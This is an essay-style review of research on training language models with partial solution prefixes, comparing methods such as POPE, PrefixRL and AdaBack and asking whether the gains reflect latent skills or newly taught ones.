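If a model nearly has a skill, a little training should be enough for it to show the skill unaided. A model that reliably takes the limit in the circle problem when given the geometric sequence should solve the whole problem after a little RL, because it only has to learn the first step. It should also learn this problem faster than equally hard problems where no prefix helps, because on those it is missing more than the first step.

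Several groups have trained models on prefixed problems, and unaided success does rise, as the first half of the prediction requires. The second half is that models learn more slowly on problems where no prefix helps. If they learned just as fast on those, success after a prefix would not predict what they can learn. The two best-known experiments don't test this. Qu and colleagues included problems in training where none of their prefixes had worked, but their scores for the hard set combine these with problems where a prefix had worked. Setlur and colleagues mostly used solutions that the tested model had found itself, so nearly every problem had some prefix that helped.

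### From robots to language models

The training method predates its use on language models. In 2017, Florensa and colleagues trained simulated robots on tasks such as fitting a ring over a peg. Each robot started close to the goal, then further away as it improved. This is called a reverse curriculum because the learner masters the end of the task first. In 2018, Salimans and Chen used the same idea for the video game Montezuma's Revenge, starting the player near the end of a single recorded game and moving the start backwards.

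R3 (Xi and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea to language models by having them complete a written solution from earlier and earlier points. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) point out that R3 is less of a curriculum than it sounds, because it cuts solutions at line breaks or into a fixed number of pieces and trains on all the pieces at once. They also report that Havrilla and colleagues moved the starting point backwards through solutions in 2024 and gained almost nothing, since RL mostly strengthened answers the model already gave fairly often.

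### Mixing guided and unguided versions

POPE, the method of Qu and colleagues, trains on two versions of each hard problem, which appear equally often. One is the problem alone, and the other adds the shortest human-written prefix that had led to a success, with an instruction to build on it. RL never trains the model to reproduce the human text.

These are the unaided success rates of Qwen3-4B-Instruct after different kinds of training on the hard set. The last two columns are contests that were not in the training data:

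| Training | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Ordinary RL | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning on prefixes and the model's own successful completions | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% |

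Ordinary RL without prefixes accounts for 13 of the 15 points that POPE adds to pass@1. Most of the rise in unaided success therefore depends on the rare correct solutions that the model could already produce. The prefixes add more to pass@16, about 10 points, so their main effect is to make more problems solvable at least occasionally.

The hard-set columns also measure success on the training problems, where a model rewarded for the answer n − k can learn to give that answer without a better argument. Learning answers this way can't explain POPE's higher scores on both contests, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so POPE's 3.5-point lead there amounts to about one problem.

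A failure to learn is also ambiguous, because the training mixture may have caused it. When Qu and colleagues added 1,000 easy problems to the hard ones, ordinary RL reached a pass@1 of 2.2% on the hard set. Adding guided versions raised the score to 14.0%. They attribute the difference to ray interference, the tendency of RL to keep improving the model on problems where it already earns rewards, at the expense of other problems. Someone who tried only the first mixture could have concluded that the model could not learn the skill.

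### Better with the prefix, worse without it

Qu and colleagues changed one instruction to find out why training on problems with prefixes also improves performance on problems without them. The standard instruction is to identify the given steps first. The new one was to use those steps without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning them.

After training with the new instruction, the model solved more problems when it had the prefix and fewer when it didn't. So a model that gets better at finishing solutions doesn't necessarily get closer to starting them.

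Qu and colleagues explain this by an overlap between the positions the model reaches with and without help. In their account, guided training teaches the model to finish from a promising position. When the model restates or revisits the given steps, it also passes through positions closer to the bare problem. Later, without help, it only has to reach one of these positions, because it has already learned to continue from there. The silent instruction prevents the revisiting, so the unaided model has to get further before it reaches a position it has learned to continue from.

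The same result has a simpler explanation. RL reinforces everything in a correct reply, including any restatement of the quoted steps. The standard instruction therefore gives the model practice in writing the human's idea in its own words, even though the human text is never a training target. The silent instruction removes this practice. If this is what happens, some of the transfer is a form of imitation, and the idea comes from the person who wrote the solution.

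Qu and colleagues compared the two trained models' unguided solutions to the circle problem. The model trained with the standard instruction looked for extreme patterns and ratios, as the prefix suggests, while the other did not. Neither used the geometric sequence, so in this case training passed on the general direction of the prefix without its decisive step. This evidence is limited and seems to rest on one solution from each model.

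### Training on prefixes from rare successes

In Setlur and colleagues' method, PrefixRL, the prefixes come mostly from the tested model's own rare correct solutions. Each prefix is prefilled into the model's response, and the training update excludes its tokens, so the model learns only from what it writes afterwards. Each problem appears in three versions with a prefix and one without.

After PrefixRL training, Llama's accuracy on the training problems without prefixes was 45 percentage points higher than with the strongest competing method, and Qwen's was 30 points higher. The competing method fine-tuned the model on the same solutions before running RL. On AIME 2025, PrefixRL improved pass@1 by 12% over this kind of baseline. It also reached a given training score with about half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions.

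In another experiment, the model trained only on prefixed problems. Accuracy rose first at prefix lengths close to those in training, then at shorter ones, and finally with no prefix. The paper calls this back-generalisation. When training used only very long prefixes, the improvement took much longer to reach problems with no prefix, but it was measurable after 800 training steps. This experiment is stronger evidence of transfer than the main result, because the model never practised these problems without a prefix.

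The model learned more than the strategies in its prefixes. Setlur and colleagues trained on prefixes of a single problem and tracked keywords in the responses. During training, the model shifted from the Erdős–Gallai theorem to Dirichlet's theorem, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of its responses at the start. The same shift occurred in its responses to the problem without a prefix.

This shows that RL can find a better strategy than the one supplied, but the strategy may not have been new to the model, which already mentioned Dirichlet's theorem occasionally. The keyword counts also cover only two problems, and a model can name a theorem without using it correctly.

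Llama improved by a similar amount with prefixes from another model family, written by Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and Qwen also improved with prefixes written by Llama. Llama had already found a correct answer to each training problem through long sampling, so the experiment doesn't test whether another model's prefixes can teach it to solve problems that were beyond it. The result does suggest that unfamiliar style is not a serious obstacle once a model can train on the other model's text.

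Setlur and colleagues also report that pass@32 on the training problems kept rising under PrefixRL but levelled off under the other methods. They interpret this as an increase in the number of solvable problems, which is true if "solvable" means solvable within 32 attempts. By that definition, a problem that the model used to solve once in 25,000 attempts and now solves once in 30 counts as newly solvable, even if RL has only made an existing solution more common.

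### Two explanations of transfer

Qu and colleagues emphasise the path the model takes through a solution, and Setlur and colleagues the parameters it uses for both prefixed and bare problems. Training on a prefixed problem changes those parameters, so a strategy that becomes more likely with the prefix can also become more likely without it.

Their main evidence is that strategy use on prefixed and bare problems rose and fell together. On one problem, this happened even though more than 90% of the prefixes lacked the keyword. They conclude that the model isn't just learning to reach the supplied steps and then adding an ending it has practised, which is how other researchers had explained training with hints.

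A further experiment placed a different hard problem and its full solution before the one to be solved. When the two problems shared a strategy, RL raised pass@4 to 63% on the training problem and to 60% on the other, which the model had seen only as context. Ordinary RL on the training problem alone raised its pass@4 to 18%. When the problems were unrelated, the extra context made little difference.

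Setlur and colleagues suggest that the model may return to the supplied text as it works and pass through positions similar to those it meets on the original problem. This is close to the overlap explanation, and Qu and colleagues rely on shared parameters to explain why nearby positions help, so the two accounts are compatible. Running PrefixRL twice, once as usual and once without rewarding rollouts that restate steps from the prefix, could show how much revisiting matters. If unaided success rose just as much in both runs, revisiting would not be necessary for the gain.

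### Learning a task that nothing else taught

Amani and colleagues built a task where the model starts with nothing useful for training to amplify. The input is a string of 16 bits. For each input bit X, the model writes two bits, Y and Z. It may choose Y freely, but Z must be 1 if the sum of X, Y and the previous Z is odd, and 0 if it is even. For the first input bit, the previous Z is set to 0. For example, if the input is 1, 0, 1 and the model chooses 0, 1, 1 for its Y bits, it must write 1, 0, 0 for its Z bits.

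A model that guesses every Z gets the whole answer right on average once in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 attempts. Amani and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on 1,024 examples with solutions, and it learned the format but not the rule. RL then made no progress because the model almost never produced a fully correct answer, so its reward stayed at 0.1, the amount for using the right format.

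The AdaBack method hides the solution gradually. For each problem, it reveals a random share of the solution. If the average reward reaches a threshold, it reveals less the next time, and otherwise it reveals more. When all but the last pair of bits is supplied, a guess is right half the time, so RL has plenty of successes to learn from. Different rollouts also show that changing the last Y changes the correct Z, so the model has a simpler rule to discover. Once the model has learned the last pair, AdaBack hides the one before it too.

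The model learned the task in under 700 training steps. R3, which mixes all the pieces together instead of moving backwards, reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 steps. Setlur and colleagues prove that on some tasks ordinary RL needs exponentially many samples, while training on prefixes from longest to shortest needs far fewer.

This undermines the inference from successful training to latent ability. Before training, the model would have succeeded by guessing alone about 50% of the time with 15 pairs supplied and 25% with 14. An experimenter could have mistaken this for a sign that the model nearly had the skill, then trained it and taken its unaided success as confirmation. Successful training may only mean that the prefixes divided the task into pieces small enough to learn.

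The model had to learn which bits to add, a rule it had no way of knowing beforehand. One could object that this isn't a new skill, since the model could probably already tell odd sums from even ones. The same disagreement over the word "skill" applies to the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, where RL taught a model to combine string functions it already knew.

On ordinary mathematics, the advantage of hiding the solution gradually was smaller. Amani and colleagues joined pairs of school problems into longer ones and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on them. Ordinary RL left accuracy at 0.0%, fine-tuning on solutions followed by RL reached 42.7%, and AdaBack reached 49.2%. The last two methods both showed the model solutions, and fine-tuning followed by RL achieved most of AdaBack's improvement. AdaBack gave no benefit where ordinary RL soon solved nearly all the training problems.

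### Adjusting the amount of help

A prefix that is useful at the start of training makes the problem too easy as the model improves. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) addresses this with AdaPrefix-GRPO, which adjusts prefix lengths throughout training to keep the success rate near 50%. The spread of rewards in a group of rollouts is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This product is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 1%, so groups near 50% provide much more training signal.

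The method lengthens or shortens all the prefixes together based on the model's success over many problems. Problems that were harder in an initial test get slightly longer prefixes than easier ones. The maximum prefix length shrinks to zero during roughly the last fifth of training, so the model finishes by practicing without prefixes.

With the same amount of training computation, AdaPrefix-GRPO's held-out accuracy was more than twice as high as ordinary RL's for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and 1.6 times as high for the 1.7-billion-parameter version. This comparison excludes the computation used for the initial tests. Memorised answers can't explain the improvement, because the held-out problems weren't used in training.

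The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and smaller models gained more. That would fit equally well with a small model learning methods from DeepSeek-R1 or already having many skills it rarely uses. To separate transfer from a habit of completing prefixes, Beliaev proposes measuring how often the model, after training, solves unaided the problems it almost never solved at first. This is a good test of transfer, but the model could succeed whether the skill was latent or new.

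*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, October 2026) gives the model outside information more directly. The model first tries each problem unaided. If it has been failing on that problem, it tries again with part of a reference solution. After each pass through the data, the method reveals one more segment of the solution if the model never succeeded on the problem, and hides one if it did. When a guided solution earns a higher reward than every unaided attempt, the method trains the model to produce that solution from the problem alone.

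Beliaev's method never trains the model to write the supplied steps, but this method may, whenever a successful guided solution restates them in the model's own words. With this method, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 26.8% on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 19.7% after ordinary RL and 21.8% after the best competing method.

Phan and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew what the model lacked. The hard problems required decisions in which the initial model had no preference for the correct choice. Ordinary RL solved 0.0% of new hard problems, while their method solved 99.5% after accepting an average of only 7.4 guided solutions per run. The same decisions recurred across problems, so a few correct examples were enough for ordinary RL to take over. Learning quickly from little help therefore does not prove that a model had a latent skill either.

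Leakage also occurred in the simulation when the model was always given the full reference solution. The model learned to use the answer in the solution, and its accuracy fell to 1%, the level of chance, when the solution was removed.

Including the prefix in the update may sometimes work better than leaving it out. *From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026) describes a method that trains small agents directly on the opening steps of a teacher's successful runs. In a text-based crafting game, replaying those steps as context was not enough, but training on them improved the agents' success over several attempts at harder tasks. Most of the paper's results come from single training runs. If the pattern holds, it suggests that those agents needed to learn the opening steps as well as how to continue from them.

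### Changing only the opening

The converse experiment trains a model only on the start of a solution and has the original model write the rest. If the original model can already finish solutions but writes poor openings, better openings alone should produce much of the benefit of RL.

In *Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Prefix Optimization*, Rocha Filho, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems. They optimised only the first few tokens of each solution, for example 32, and had the unchanged reference model write the rest. One version groups possible openings into clusters and picks the best. The other uses RL to train a small adapter model that writes the opening.

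Both versions improved accuracy significantly with a tiny fraction of the usual training compute. Because the reference model never changed, it must already have been able to finish those solutions. Rocha Filho and colleagues conclude that at least some of the gains from RL come from making a better solution strategy more common.

Their examples of strategies are quite general. An opening such as "## Step 1: To find" leads to a step-by-step solution, while "def solve():" leads to a program. Choosing between these is different from thinking of a geometric sequence, so the result may not apply to problems that the model fails for lack of an idea. The openings also need the same leakage checks as any other prefix, because 32 tokens are enough to state a short answer.

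Other work also finds that openings have a large influence. In *Well Begun, Half Done*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues concentrated RL on the early part of a model's own solutions and reported better accuracy than standard methods while training on 26% of the tokens. *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* (2026) describes an earlier method that fine-tuned on as few as the first eight tokens and matched fine-tuning on complete, correct solutions. In these experiments, the trained model also writes the rest of the solution, so its later reasoning may have changed too. They therefore show less precisely where the improvement occurs than the experiment with an unchanged reference model.

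### Was the skill released or taught?

The training results allow two readings. On the first, the model already had the skill, and training made it more likely to use it. On the second, the prefixes brought in information that the model lacked, and training taught it something new. How plausible each one is depends partly on where the solutions came from and what the training reinforced:

| Method | Source of the solutions | Text that training reinforces |
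|---|---|---|
| POPE | People | Unaided solutions and replies to quoted prefixes, including any restatement |
| PrefixRL | Mostly the model's own rare successes | Unaided solutions and continuations |
| AdaPrefix-GRPO | DeepSeek-R1 | Continuations, then unaided solutions |
| Method of Phan and colleagues | Reference solutions in the training set | Unaided solutions and successful guided solutions |

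PrefixRL with the model's own solutions gives the strongest support for the first reading. The only outside information is the verifier's judgement of which attempt was correct. Picking out one success among 25,000 attempts supplies about 15 bits (log₂ 25,000), far less than a written solution could contain. The parity task and the simulation by Phan and colleagues support the second reading, because the initial models had no useful tendency for training to amplify. Both readings could apply to training with solutions from humans or a stronger model.

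The most direct control would test the second half of the original prediction by taking problems with equally low unaided success and separating those where a short, non-leaking prefix helps from those where none does. Training on prefixed problems would not compare the two groups fairly. With RL, the model learns nothing from a problem where no prefix leads to a success, so the second group would lag because of the training method, whatever the model's latent abilities.

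Fine-tuning on the same number of complete solutions would give the model a usable training signal both for problems where prefixes help and for problems where they don't. The experimenter should then test the model on new problems that need the same ideas, since it could have memorised the training answers. If the model improves faster on the group where prefixes help, the prefix test helps predict learning. The solutions in both groups should have similar lengths and styles, because the model may learn faster from text that resembles its own.

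A second control would locate the change. The experimenter takes the model before and after training, has one of them write the first 200 tokens and lets the other continue. These success rates are invented:

| | Original model continues | Trained model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Original model opens | 1% | 4% |
| Trained model opens | 35% | 40% |

The original model can finish most of the solutions that the trained model can finish, so training mainly improved the openings. If the 35% and the 4% were swapped, training would mainly have improved the model's ability to complete a solution after the opening. The openings must not contain the answer, and each model should also continue its own openings through the same procedure, to catch formatting errors.

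Even a clear result in the first case would show only that the model could already finish the solution before training. It may have learned the decisive idea from the prefixes. To check, the experimenter can count how often the idea appears in the original model's unaided openings and repeat the training with prefixes that stop just before it. If the idea already appeared once in a hundred openings and becomes common even when no prefix contains it, training probably made the model more likely to use an idea it already had. The model probably learned the idea from the prefixes if it never appears in 100,000 of the original openings and becomes common only after training with prefixes that contain it.

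Finally, the amount of training needs a baseline. The experimenter can invent a task of similar length with a rule that the model can't have met before, as Amani and colleagues did, and train on it with the same method and budget. If the model needs at least as much training to solve the real problems unaided as it does to solve the invented task, a seemingly modest amount of training gives no reason to think that the skill was latent.
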